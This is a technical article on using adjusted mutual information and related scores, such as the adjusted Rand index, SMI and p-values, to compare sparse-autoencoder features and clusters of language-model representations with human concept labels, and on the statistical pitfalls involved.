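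Averaging AMI over datasets with 8, 10 and 18 categories is harder to justify, because the score depends on how the labels divide the items. For this reason, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which compares clusters of a model's internal states with emotion labels, uses AMI mainly within one set of labels. It also varies the number of clusters, $K$, from 2 to 35, instead of fixing it at the number of human labels, to see what grouping the states support.

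AMI also requires a definite category for every item, but the psychology studies examined how loosely people apply categories. McCloskey and Glucksberg collected their data to show that membership is a matter of degree. A dress is clearly clothing and a bandaid much less so, but the AMI calculation treats both as full members of the category. The word vectors have a similar problem because each word gets one vector and one cluster, however many meanings it has. The median word in the data has two dictionary senses, and "saw" has 28.

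AMI can't detect differences within a category either. Shani and colleagues therefore tested separately whether typical members of a category, such as a robin among birds, lie closer to the category in the model than atypical ones. The rank correlations between this closeness and human typicality ratings were mostly weak. They were between 0.25 and 0.38 for the static embeddings of BERT-large and below 0.2 for most larger models.

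### Words grouped by their active features

Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to be easier to interpret than the dense vectors they come from, so they might recover human categories better. Bolik and colleagues tested this on data assembled by Shani and colleagues, using eight language models and 35 types of autoencoder. Thirty of these were Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features and three levels of sparsity. The other five were for GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

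They placed each word after "This is a", ran the autoencoder on the word's tokens, and recorded the set of features that fired on any of them. They measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard similarity of their sets, the number of shared features divided by the number in either set. If two words activate 60 features each and share 20, the two sets contain 100 distinct features and the similarity is 0.2.

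They then subtracted the similarity from 1 to get a distance and clustered the words with K-medoids. This method resembles k-means but uses actual words as cluster centres, so it needs only the distances between pairs of words. As before, $K$ was the number of human categories. For comparison, they clustered the dense vectors from the same layers by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. They calculated AMI using the larger of the two entropies as the normaliser.

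With static embeddings, the dense vectors had an AMI between 0.06 and 0.12, and the feature sets had a lower AMI, between 0.003 and 0.098. The researchers obtained the feature sets by applying the lowest layer's autoencoder to the raw embeddings, where it may work poorly because it was trained on a different kind of vector. They describe their dense result of around 0.1 as consistent with Shani and colleagues. It is consistent with the appendix table in that earlier paper, but not with the 0.45 in its main text.

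Context made a large difference. Across the layers, the AMI of the dense vectors ranged from near zero to about 0.5 and tended to rise with depth. The feature sets followed a broadly similar upward trend, and different autoencoders for the same model resembled one another more than they resembled the dense vectors. The highest value at any layer was as follows:

| Model | Dense vectors | Feature sets | Autoencoder types |
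|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379 to 0.463 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391 to 0.470 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367 to 0.466 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357 to 0.461 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271 to 0.444 | 6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217 to 0.218 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295 to 0.297 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 | 1 |

The feature sets beat the dense vectors in only 4 of the 35 cases. All four involve Gemma models with at least 4 billion parameters and the least sparse dictionaries, which activate roughly 60 to 150 features per token. The least sparse Gemma dictionary had a higher peak than the most sparse one of the same model and width in all ten comparisons. One plausible reason is that larger feature sets allow finer distinctions between words.

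Some of the gaps are hard to interpret. The medium-sparsity Gemma dictionaries and the Mistral autoencoders exist for only some layers, so their peaks are taken over fewer layers and are less likely to be high. The paper reports the peaks without error bars, so a difference of 0.02 in either direction is weak evidence. The overall conclusion, that feature sets do no better than dense vectors at recovering human categories, doesn't depend on those small gaps.

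Features also showed no advantage on the typicality test. Within a category, the similarity between an item's feature set and the category name's was essentially uncorrelated with human typicality ratings. Similarities between feature sets did follow those between the model's dense vectors, though not exactly.

A second experiment suggests why feature sets are an unreliable basis for clustering. In 200 sequences, Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and checked which of the noun's original features still fired on it. Between 20% and 60% of them typically disappeared, and more disappeared as they added adjectives. Features therefore don't simply add up, as they would if "shovel" kept all its features in "yellow shovel" and gained some for "yellow".

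Feature absorption could explain part of this, but the loss rates were similar in the nested Gemma dictionaries, which are less prone to absorption, and in other types of autoencoder. Some loss is unavoidable in designs that keep a fixed number of features active, because every new feature displaces an old one. A word's feature set therefore depends on the sentence around it as well as on its meaning, which means its cluster does too.

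A low AMI for the clusters is weak evidence that no single feature matches a category. Suppose every word activates 60 features and the dictionary has a bird feature that fires on every bird and nothing else. Two birds that share only this feature have a Jaccard similarity of 1/119, or 0.008. A bird and a tool that share two irrelevant features, perhaps ones that respond to short words, have a similarity of 2/118, or 0.017. The clustering may then put the bird with the tool, although the bird feature on its own would have an AMI of 1 with the bird label.

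### Features grouped by where they fire

Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire in the same passages also point in similar directions, much as brain areas with a shared function lie close together. They studied an autoencoder trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 16,000 features, with an average of 41 active per token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, using up to 1,024 tokens from each.

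They divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired in the same block. A feature counted as firing only if its activation exceeded 1, which is stricter than the usual cut-off at zero. Blocks of this length group features that fire in the same kind of document, even if those features never fire on the same token.

They used these counts to calculate five measures of how strongly each pair of features was associated. They then applied spectral clustering, which finds groups in a table of pairwise similarities, and called the groups lobes. They made a second clustering from the cosine similarity of the features' decoder vectors, the directions that the autoencoder adds up to rebuild an activation, and used AMI to compare the two clusterings. The phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, gave the best match of the five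 measures.

To check that the match was not a coincidence, they randomly shuffled the labels of the geometric clusters and recalculated AMI. The actual AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled values. In a second test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy with random vectors.

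These results leave almost no doubt that the two groupings are related, but 954 standard deviations need not mean close agreement. Suppose there are two lobes and two geometric clusters, all of equal size. Under the permutation model, $2N$ times the MI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. One standard deviation of MI is then

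$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2N} \approx \frac{0.707}{16{,}000} \approx 0.000044 \text{ nats}$$

and 954 of them come to about 0.042 nats. The maximum is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so the AMI is only about 0.06. In such a table, 64% of the features would be in the matching cluster, compared with 50% by chance.

The number of standard deviations depends heavily on the number of features. The same 64% match would be about 60 standard deviations above chance with 1,000 features and about 60,000 with a million. The number of groups also matters. With groups of equal size, 954 standard deviations corresponds to an AMI of about 0.08 for three lobes, 0.16 for ten and 0.5 for fifty. Li and colleagues plot their AMI values in a figure, but they don't give the number of lobes in the caption where they report the 954 standard deviations. For the two-lobe and three-lobe groupings they illustrate, 954 standard deviations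 would mean weak agreement.

The shuffled labels are also an easy baseline to beat. Features split from one concept tend to have similar directions and fire in similar documents. Many such small families could produce some agreement between the clusterings without any large-scale organisation. The paper's appendix shows that features with similar directions tend to co-occur, more so at layer 12 than at layer 0. Shuffling destroys these local relationships along with the larger ones, so the test can't distinguish the effect of small families from that of large-scale organisation.

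Neither partition in this comparison comes from human labels. The researchers used human labels, the Pile's names for its sources, only afterwards to interpret the lobes. For each block of text from 10,000 documents, they recorded the lobe with the largest share of its features firing. One lobe dominated on code and mathematics, another on dialogue and short texts, and a third on scientific papers. Each block has one dominant lobe and one source, so AMI could have measured how well the two groupings agree, but the researchers reported only how often each lobe dominated in each source.

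### Mutual information for single features

No published study appears to use AMI to score single features against single human concepts. All three studies above use AMI to evaluate a whole procedure, including the choice of similarity measure, clustering method and number of clusters, so a low score may come from any of these choices. Klotz and colleagues match features directly with annotated concepts, but they use F1, which combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct with the share of the concept's items that the feature finds.

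Some researchers have calculated MI for individual features without correcting for chance. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) measures how well a feature's firing distinguishes between two datasets, $A$ and $B$. It gives both datasets equal weight, whatever their size. If the feature fires on a share $p_A$ of the texts in one and $p_B$ in the other, the MI is

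$$I = h\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_A)+h(p_B)}{2}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $p$. A feature that fires on 20% of the texts in $A$ and 5% of those in $B$ has an MI of 0.027 nats, about 4% of the maximum. The label here is the dataset a text comes from. It would amount to a concept label only if the datasets differed in that concept and in little else.

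*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses MI to compare features with one another, a stage that involves no human labels. For every pair, it computes the MI between whether one feature fired on a sample and whether the other did, and divides it by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies. It then links the top-scoring 1% of pairs and searches the resulting network for tightly connected clusters. Discarding clusters with fewer than four features leaves 814.

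The use closest to a concept-matching score is in *AlignSAE* (2025), which adds training on concept labels so that each concept gets its own designated feature. An appendix reports the mutual information gap, which in its usual form is the difference between the highest and second-highest MI that individual features have with a concept, divided by the concept's entropy. A standard autoencoder scored 0.000.

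A gap of zero means something different from an AMI of zero. If two features each carry 0.3 nats about a concept, the gap between them is zero, although both are informative. Feature splitting can easily produce such ties. Consistent with this, the paper also found that in the standard autoencoder, a concept's average activation was spread over the equivalent of hundreds to thousands of features.

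## Rare features and unequal group sizes

Large dictionaries commonly contain features that fire on one token in ten thousand, and many labelled concepts are about as rare. For a feature and a concept this rare, the permutation model is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how AMI behaves.

### One rare feature and one rare label

A feature that fires on 100 of 1,000,000 tokens and a concept label that applies to 100 of them each have an entropy of 0.00102 nats, so every normaliser gives the same score. If the feature and the label are unrelated, their expected overlap is $100 \times 100 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.01$ tokens, so they usually share none.

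| Shared tokens | Chance of this under random shuffling | MI (millionths of a nat) | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 in 100 | 0.01 | −0.00004 |
| 1 | 1 in 101 | 3.6 | 0.0035 |
| 2 | 1 in 21,000 | 8.6 | 0.0084 |
| 3 | 1 in 6.4 million | 14.2 | 0.014 |
| 10 | negligible | 60 | 0.059 |
| 50 | negligible | 407 | 0.40 |
| 100 | negligible | 1,021 | 1 |

Weighting each MI by its probability gives an expected MI of $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$ nats. More than three-quarters of this comes from the 1% of shuffles with a single shared token. The exact formula still centres the score at zero, because it sums over each possible count and doesn't rely on the counts being large. As a result, 99% of unrelated features score very slightly below zero, and the other 1% score about a hundred times as far above it.

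The mean AMI of unrelated features is therefore still zero, but almost none of them scores exactly zero. Their scores take only a few values, and the distribution has a long right tail. In this example, an AMI above zero shows only that the feature and the label share at least one token. About 1% of unrelated features do, so a researcher who searches thousands of features will find many that score above zero by chance.

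A common large-sample approximation overestimates the expected MI here. For two unrelated yes-or-no variables, it gives about $1/(2N)$, or $5 \times 10^{-7}$ nats for a million tokens, which is eleven times the exact value. It relies on a chi-squared approximation, which by the usual rule of thumb needs an expected count of at least 5 in every cell of the table. At these firing rates, that would take 500 million tokens. Subtracting the approximate value would give unrelated features an average score of −0.0004 instead of zero. This makes no practical difference to a feature that scores 0.4, but it would distort any threshold set close to zero.

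Standardised scores are even more misleading. The significance test that Vinh and colleagues proposed in 2009 assumes that MI is approximately normally distributed. With the correct variance, the AMI of unrelated features in this example has a standard deviation of 0.00036, so one shared token puts the AMI almost ten standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, that would happen less than once in $10^{22}$ shuffles, but it happens about once in a hundred.

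### Scores that depend on a few firings

Even a real match can have an unstable score. Suppose each of a feature's firings has an independent 50% chance of being on the concept, and the feature and the label are equally common in the sample. With 100 firings, the overlap is between 42 and 58 about 90% of the time, which puts AMI between 0.32 and 0.48.

A sample of 100,000 tokens at the same rates has only ten firings and ten labelled tokens. The overlap is between 3 and 7 about 90% of the time, which gives an AMI between 0.22 and 0.60. Subtracting the chance average does not reduce this variation. A published score for a rare feature is therefore hard to judge without the numbers of firings and labelled items, which are more informative than the total number of tokens.

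### The same match at different firing rates

AMI scores also aren't comparable across firing rates. In the table below, the feature and the label are equally common, and their overlap is always halfway between the chance value and a perfect match. The sample is large enough that the chance correction is negligible.

| Firing rate of feature and label | Share of firings on the concept | AMI |
|---|---|---|
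| 50% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.37 |
| 0.01% | 50.005% | 0.40 |

The score doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although in every row the feature is the same fraction of the way from chance to a perfect match. This is because MI is logarithmic. When a concept is rare, knowing that a token has it removes a lot of uncertainty, so a correct firing adds more to the MI relative to the entropy. As the firing rate goes to zero, AMI slowly approaches the share of firings that are correct.

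A half-correct feature for a very rare concept is more informative, in the information-theoretic sense, than a half-correct feature for a common one. However, this gives rare features a built-in advantage when a researcher uses the scores to test whether they match their concepts better than dense features do. Comparing features with similar firing rates against the same label largely avoids this problem.

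### A feature inside a concept

The examples so far used groups of equal size. With feature splitting, a feature often covers only part of a concept, and the normaliser can then affect the score more than the feature's behaviour does.

Suppose a label applies to 1,000 of a million tokens, and a feature fires on 200 of those and nowhere else. The feature has perfect precision but misses four-fifths of the labeled tokens. In a more extreme case, 200,000 of the tokens are nouns, and a feature fires on only 100 of them and nowhere else.

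| Normaliser | 200 tokens inside 1,000 | 100 tokens inside 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.29 | 0.0006 |
| Maximum | 0.18 | 0.0003 |

Normalising by the minimum entropy favours pure features and only lightly penalises them for covering little of the concept. A nested feature still scores below 1, because two yes-or-no groupings reach 1 only if they are exact matches or exact opposites. Normalising by the maximum penalises every difference in size. When the sizes are far apart, the smaller entropy adds almost nothing to the arithmetic mean, so the mean is close to half the maximum. Scores normalised by the mean are then nearly twice as high as those normalised by the maximum, but equally insensitive to purity.

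These differences can change which feature ranks highest. For example, a noisier feature that fires on 1,000 tokens, 450 of them on the concept, is as common as the label, so it scores 0.32 with every normaliser. The pure feature with 200 firings ranks above it with the minimum and the geometric mean, but below it with the arithmetic mean and the maximum. Since the main 2009 definition and scikit-learn's default use different means, two researchers could each use "standard" AMI and choose different features.

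None of these four choices distinguishes a feature nested inside a concept from a concept nested inside a feature. If the feature fires on 1,000 tokens and the concept covers 200 of them, the feature fires on every concept token, but 80% of its firings are outside the concept. It still has the same AMI as the pure feature, 0.74 with the minimum and 0.18 with the maximum, because its table of counts is the same with the rows and columns exchanged.

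Dividing by the label's entropy alone would distinguish the two features, giving the pure feature 0.18 and the overactive one 0.74. This suits a researcher who mainly wants to find every instance of a concept, but it's a poor choice for someone who wants to treat a feature's firings as evidence that the concept is present. The Python package *clustering-mi*, by Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, includes an asymmetric normalisation intended to remove the biases of symmetric ones.

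### Skewed labels with several categories

The normaliser causes a different problem when a label has one dominant category and several rare ones. Vinh and colleagues (2010) discuss such an example from Wu and colleagues' work on evaluating k-means clusterings. The following version has 50 items in five categories of 30, 10, 6, 2 and 2.

The even solution has five clusters of ten items. It splits the largest category among three clusters, gives the second-largest its own cluster and puts the three rare categories together in the last one. The skewed solution gives every category its own cluster, but wrongly puts three items from the largest category in the second-largest category's cluster and two items the other way around. Most people would prefer the skewed solution, which recovers all three rare categories perfectly.

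| Normaliser | Normalised MI: even | Normalised MI: skewed | AMI: even | AMI: skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

With the minimum as the normaliser, normalised MI and AMI are both higher for the even solution. Its MI is higher, at 0.950 nats against 0.866, because 40 of the 50 items are in single-category clusters and only ten are in the mixed cluster. The other normalisers give the correct order because they also depend on the solution's own entropy, which is higher for the even solution, at 1.61 nats against 1.16.

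The correction for chance subtracts 0.184 nats from the even solution and 0.152 from the skewed one, which isn't enough to change their order under the minimum. This is expected, because the even solution's advantage doesn't come from chance. Dividing by the label's entropy also gives the wrong order in this example, because the label has the smaller entropy in both comparisons and the division is therefore the same as using the minimum.

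### AMI and the adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index, the main alternative to AMI, counts how many pairs of items are together in both groupings and corrects that count for chance in the same way as AMI does. On the 50-item example, it scores the even solution 0.39 and the skewed solution 0.70, which separates the two much more clearly than any version of AMI.

The two scores look unrelated, but both come from one family, based on a generalised entropy with an adjustable parameter $q$:

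$$H_q(U) = \frac{1}{q-1}\left(1 - \sum_i \left(\frac{a_i}{N}\right)^q\right)$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. At $q = 2$, it is the probability that two items drawn at random with replacement belong to different groups. Adding the entropies of the two partitions and subtracting the entropy of their cross-classification gives a generalised MI. Correcting it for chance under the permutation model and normalising by the arithmetic mean gives AMI in the limit $q \to 1$ and exactly the adjusted Rand index at $q = 2$.

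The parameter $q$ controls how much small groups matter. A group with 1% of the items contributes 0.046 nats to ordinary entropy. At $q = 2$, its share enters the sum as $0.01^2$, or 0.0001, while a group with half the items enters as 0.25. Most pairs of items in the same group come from large groups, so a score that counts pairs depends mostly on large groups.

Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of items in a cell of the contingency table, $p_i$ and $p_j$ the shares in its row and column, and $\delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - p_i p_j$ the difference from what independence would give. When the differences are small relative to the expected shares, MI is approximately

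$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{p_i\,p_j}$$

The denominator gives extra weight to cells that would be nearly empty by chance. The Rand index has a corresponding squared term without a denominator, and a linear term, $4\sum p_i p_j \delta_{ij}$, which is larger when the excess agreement is in cells where both groups are big.

Gates illustrates the difference with three tables of 100 items, each comparing two groupings with group sizes of 60, 20 and 20. All three have an adjusted Rand index of 0.342, because they contain the same number of matching pairs, but their normalised MI is 0.218, 0.386 and 0.598. In the table with the lowest normalised MI, the agreement is mostly in the large group and the small groups match poorly, while in the table with the highest, one of the groups of 20 matches perfectly.

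The approximation is much less useful for one rare feature and one rare label. With 100 firings, 100 labelled tokens and one token in common, the observed overlap is 100 times its expected value. The approximate formula gives about $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$ nats, more than 13 times the true MI. Gates notes that the expansion is unreliable when agreement is concentrated in cells with small expected shares, and rare features are an extreme case. The argument's direction still holds here, but the weights it implies don't apply.

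Researchers often use the adjusted Rand index when the reference has large groups of similar size, and AMI when the reference is unbalanced and has small groups. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning in genetics* similarly says that AMI is likely to be more accurate if some disease subtypes are rarer than others.

Another experiment by Gates supports the part of the guideline about small groups. It starts with 1,000 items in groups of 800, 100 and 100, then exchanges items between the two small groups. MI falls quickly, while the adjusted Rand index falls only slightly. When half of each small group has moved to the other, nothing distinguishes the two groups, but the adjusted Rand index is still 0.96, while AMI is 0.78. The 0.96 is therefore of little use to someone who cares about the rare categories.

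AMI is still far from neutral about small groups, however, as two imperfect clusterings of the same 800, 100 and 100 items show. One merges the two small groups, and the other splits the large group in half but leaves the small ones intact. The adjusted Rand index is 0.95 for the merged version and 0.42 for the split version, while AMI with the arithmetic mean is 0.88 and 0.70. The gap is much smaller with AMI, but the clustering that loses the distinction between the two rare categories still scores higher.

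The guideline matters less when groups are equal in size. In an experiment with two groups of 500, Gates found that MI fell faster than the adjusted Rand index as more items changed groups. If 10% of each group moves to the other, AMI is 0.53 and the adjusted Rand index is 0.64. Both fall steadily until half the items have moved, so they rank the clusterings in the same order.

The guideline also offers little help with a single feature and a yes-or-no label, where the adjusted Rand index doesn't overlook rare matches. In the earlier comparison of equally good matches at different firing rates, the index rises from 0.25 at a rate of 50% to 0.50 at 0.01%, so it has the same comparability problem as AMI. However, most of that change happens above a firing rate of 10%. As the rate falls below 1%, the index barely changes, while AMI keeps drifting upwards. This gives the adjusted Rand index a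 modest advantage for comparing rare features with one another.

### Giving every category equal weight

Cell biologists have a similar problem with rare categories. They measure gene activity in individual cells, combine samples from different laboratories, cluster the cells and score the clusters against known cell types. A rare cell type may matter most to them, but it hardly affects the score.

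*The differential impacts of dataset imbalance in single-cell data integration* (Maan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced balanced versions of several clustering scores, including AMI. These reweight the contingency table to give every true category equal weight, however many items it has. The published version, *Characterizing the impacts of dataset imbalance on single-cell data integration* (2024), covers 2,600 experiments in combining samples, up from 1,600 in the preprint.

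The first tests used simulated data. In one case, k-means merged a small category with a larger one, and balanced AMI was lower than plain AMI. In the other, a large category overlapped two small ones, and k-means split the large category but assigned most points in the small ones correctly. Balanced AMI was then higher. Balanced AMI can therefore be higher or lower than plain AMI, depending on how well the clustering recovers the small categories.

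The weighting also changed a ranking on real data. Maan and colleagues took two samples of blood cells with equal numbers of six cell types and removed 90% of two types from one sample. They combined the samples with four methods (scVI, Harmony, Scanorama and BBKNN), clustered the cells and averaged several scores, including AMI. With the plain scores, scVI came first and BBKNN came last, barely better than the untreated data. With the balanced scores, Harmony came first and BBKNN overtook Scanorama, and both BBKNN and Scanorama were clearly better than the untreated data.

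Maan and colleagues consider the balanced result more valid because they expected all the methods to beat the untreated data. This is reasonable, but it means judging a score by whether it gives the expected answer. Their better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise each cell type. When they removed cells of one type, the balanced adjusted Rand index tracked the classifier's accuracy on that type more closely than the plain version did.

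Equal weighting would also reverse the ranking of the two clusterings of 800, 100 and 100 items. If each category counts for a third, normalised MI is 0.73 for the clustering that merges the small groups and 0.90 for the one that splits the large group, ignoring the small correction for chance. This is probably the right order for a researcher who grouped words into human categories and cares as much about the small categories as the large ones.

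The method is not symmetric, because someone has to decide which partition is the true one. Maan and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter when one partition consists of reference labels, as it does for autoencoder features. Noise is a more practical problem, because reweighting a small category multiplies the effect of every item in it. If the label applies to 100 tokens in a million and the labelled and unlabelled groups get equal weight, each labelled token counts as much as 9,999 unlabelled ones. A single coincidental match then raises the score to about 0.009, compared with 0.0035 without reweighting.

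For a yes-or-no concept label, a more serious objection to equal weights is that false positives barely lower the score. Suppose a feature fires on all 100 labelled tokens and on 900 others, so nine firings in ten are wrong. Plain AMI with the arithmetic mean is 0.16. With equal weights, the score is above 0.99, because the 900 mistakes are less than 0.1% of the "concept absent" category. No one wants to give that category half the weight, because it covers all the other text, where rare features make most of their mistakes.

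Balanced AMI is therefore better suited to labels with several meaningful categories, such as topics or parts of speech, than to one rare concept. Even for those labels, it makes sense to report both balanced and plain AMI, as *DR-GEM enables self-supervised machine learning for single-cell embeddings and annotations* does for cell types. A large gap between the two scores shows that rare and common categories match to different degrees.

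## Choosing the best-matching feature among thousands

For a feature picked in advance, AMI averages zero over random shuffles. But researchers usually score every feature in the dictionary against a label and report the best. Even when unrelated features average zero, this selection bias pushes the expected best score above zero. Similarly, a die roll minus 3.5 averages zero, but the highest of a hundred such results is almost certain to be 2.5.

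The correction for chance can't remove selection bias, because it depends only on the group sizes. If all the features fire equally often, it lowers every feature's MI by the same amount. This leaves the spread of the MIs unchanged, and the spread determines how far the best score lies above the average.

### A dictionary of unrelated features

Suppose a label applies to 10 of 10,000 items, and a dictionary has 16,384 features that each fire on 10 items at random, independently of the label and of one another. The label and the features each have an entropy of 0.0079 nats. The expected MI is $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ nats, less than a thousandth of the entropy, so the correction hardly changes any score.

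| Items shared with the label | Probability for one feature | Expected number of features | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 16,221 | −0.0005 |
| 1 | 1 in 101 | 163 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.66 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 1 in 11.6 million | 0.0014 | 0.191 |

Although every feature is unrelated to the label, about 160 features share one item with it, and the probability that at least one shares two is 48%. The best AMI therefore averages 0.08. A real but weak feature that shared two of its ten firings with the label would score no higher than the best unrelated feature often does by chance.

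The best chance score rises slowly with the size of the dictionary, because each additional shared item is hundreds of times less likely than the last:

| Features | At least one shares 2 items | At least one shares 3 items | Average best AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4% | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 16,384 | 48% | 0.14% | 0.08 |
| 262,144 | nearly 100% | 2% | 0.12 |
| 1,048,576 | nearly 100% | 9% | 0.12 |
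| 34 million | nearly 100% | 95% | 0.19 |

These figures assume independent features. Real dictionaries contain many features that fire on similar items, so they behave like smaller dictionaries of independent ones.

### More labelled items, lower chance scores

The number of labelled items matters much more than the number of features. For unrelated pairs, $2N$ times the MI is approximately chi-squared, and the largest of $M$ independent values is roughly $2 \ln M$. Dividing by $2N$ turns it back into an MI, and dividing by the entropy $H$ gives

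$$\text{best chance AMI} \approx \frac{\ln M}{N H}$$

For a rare label with $K$ positive items, $NH$ is about $K(1 + \ln(N/K))$. At a fixed labelling rate, ten times as many positive items therefore make the best chance score about ten times smaller. The formula is about a third too high for 16,384 features, but exact chi-squared percentiles give better predictions. In the following table, the label and each of the 16,384 features cover 0.1% of the items, and only features that overlap with the label more than expected can win:

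| Positive items | Expected overlap | Typical best overlap | Its AMI | Chi-squared prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 or 2 | 0.046 or 0.114 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 25 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |

The restriction on direction matters in the last row because there is a 52% chance that at least one feature shares no items with the label, and that feature's AMI of 0.00012 would exceed the AMI of the best positive match.

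The approximation is inaccurate when the expected overlap is far below 1. With 10 positive items, it predicts a best score between 0.046 and 0.114, where no score is possible. Its p-values are also too small. For one shared item, it gives a p-value of 0.64% when the correct value is 1%, and for two shared items its p-value is about half the correct one.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

When Romano and colleagues proposed standardised mutual information (SMI) in 2014, they found that AMI favours clusterings with more groups when a researcher picks the best of several clusterings. They compared a reference clustering of 500 items in 10 equal groups with six random clusterings, which had 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 groups, and recorded which one scored highest in each of 5,000 trials. With a fair score, each would come out highest 16.7% of the time. The clustering with 22 groups scored highest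 more than 90% of the time under plain MI and 24% of the time under AMI. The one with two groups scored highest only 8% of the time under AMI.

All six clusterings have an average AMI of zero, but the scores of those with more groups vary more, so they are high more often. Choosing by AMI also favoured clusterings that covered fewer items. When five random clusterings covered between 20 and 100 of the same 100 items, the one covering 20 had the highest AMI far more often than the one covering 100. The same bias could affect comparisons of features across labels with different numbers of missing annotations.

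SMI divides by the standard deviation instead of an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{SMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(I)}}$$

With this score, each of the six clusterings scored highest about equally often. The choice of normaliser also has no effect, because AMI is a linear function of MI when the group sizes are fixed, so standardising either one gives the same result.

SMI is slow to compute for partitions with many groups, since its computing time grows with the cube of the number of items. Romano and colleagues needed 11 seconds to compute it for two clusterings of 350 items in four groups each. Klede and colleagues showed that the sampling method behind FastAMI reduces this time. For a single feature and a yes-or-no label, neither method is necessary. The overlap determines the MI, so a researcher can list every possible overlap (only eleven in the example above) with its probability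 and calculate the standard deviation directly.

Standardising doesn't help with the 16,384 features, however, because they all fire equally often, so SMI ranks them exactly as AMI does. The roughly 160 features with one shared item are each 9.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the thousands tied at zero overlap are 0.1 below it. The rule of thumb in the 2014 paper doesn't help detect the problem either. It is to use SMI when there are more than three candidates and an average of fewer than five items per cell of the table. This example averages 2,500 items per cell, even though the cell that matters, the count of shared items, has an expected value of 0.01.

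If features fire at different rates, standardising can even put them in the wrong order. A feature that fires on one item has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the label, and when it does, its SMI is very high:

| Unrelated feature | Chance of a match at least this good | AMI (arithmetic mean) | SMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires once, on a labelled item | 1 in 1,000 | 0.16 | 32 |
| Fires on 10 items, 2 labelled | 1 in 25,000 | 0.11 | 24 |
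| Fires on 10 items, 3 labelled | 1 in 11.6 million | 0.19 | 41 |

Both AMI and SMI rank the single matching firing above the two shared items, although the single match is 25 times more likely to happen by chance. If 1,000 features in a dictionary each fired once, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would fire on a labeled item.

SMI values are also hard to turn into probabilities. A normal distribution is badly wrong for rare features, so Romano and colleagues suggest Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution and limits the chance of an SMI of at least $\lambda$ to no more than $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. For one shared item the bound is 1.02%, close to the true 1%, but for two it is 0.17%, which is 42 times too high. A perfect match on all ten items has an SMI of 213 and a bound of $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying that bound by 16,384 candidates gives 0.36, so even a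 perfect feature would fail a 5% test.

### Ranking by p-value

Klede, Altstidl and colleagues, in *p-value Adjustment for Monotonous, Unbiased, and Fast Clustering Comparison* (2023), define their score as the share of shuffles with a lower MI than the observed one, counting each tie as half. A score of 0.5 is typical of chance, and a score near 1 means that few shuffles reach the observed MI.

Their argument against AMI separates two kinds of bias. A score has type I bias if its average for random clusterings depends on the group sizes. AMI removes this bias but still has type II bias, which means that random clusterings with some group sizes outscore those with other group sizes more than half the time against the same reference. In their smallest example, the reference splits four items into two pairs, and a random clustering with two groups has a higher AMI than one with three groups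 in 11 out of 21 comparisons.

SMI reduces type II bias, but moving a clustering closer to the reference can lower its SMI. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) extended standardisation to the family of scores that includes the Rand index. Klede and colleagues recommend the p-value of the Rand index because, unlike the p-value of MI, it always rises when a clustering improves by their definition.

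They also give a proof that the p-value has no type II bias, but ties undermine the proof. In the four-item example, the p-value ranks the clusterings exactly as SMI does, so it also favors two groups in 25 out of 42 comparisons, which is further from one half than AMI's share. This happens because some two-group clusterings have three items in one group and one in the other. Their MI is the same in every shuffle, so they always score 0.5 and beat the three-group clusterings that do worse than average.

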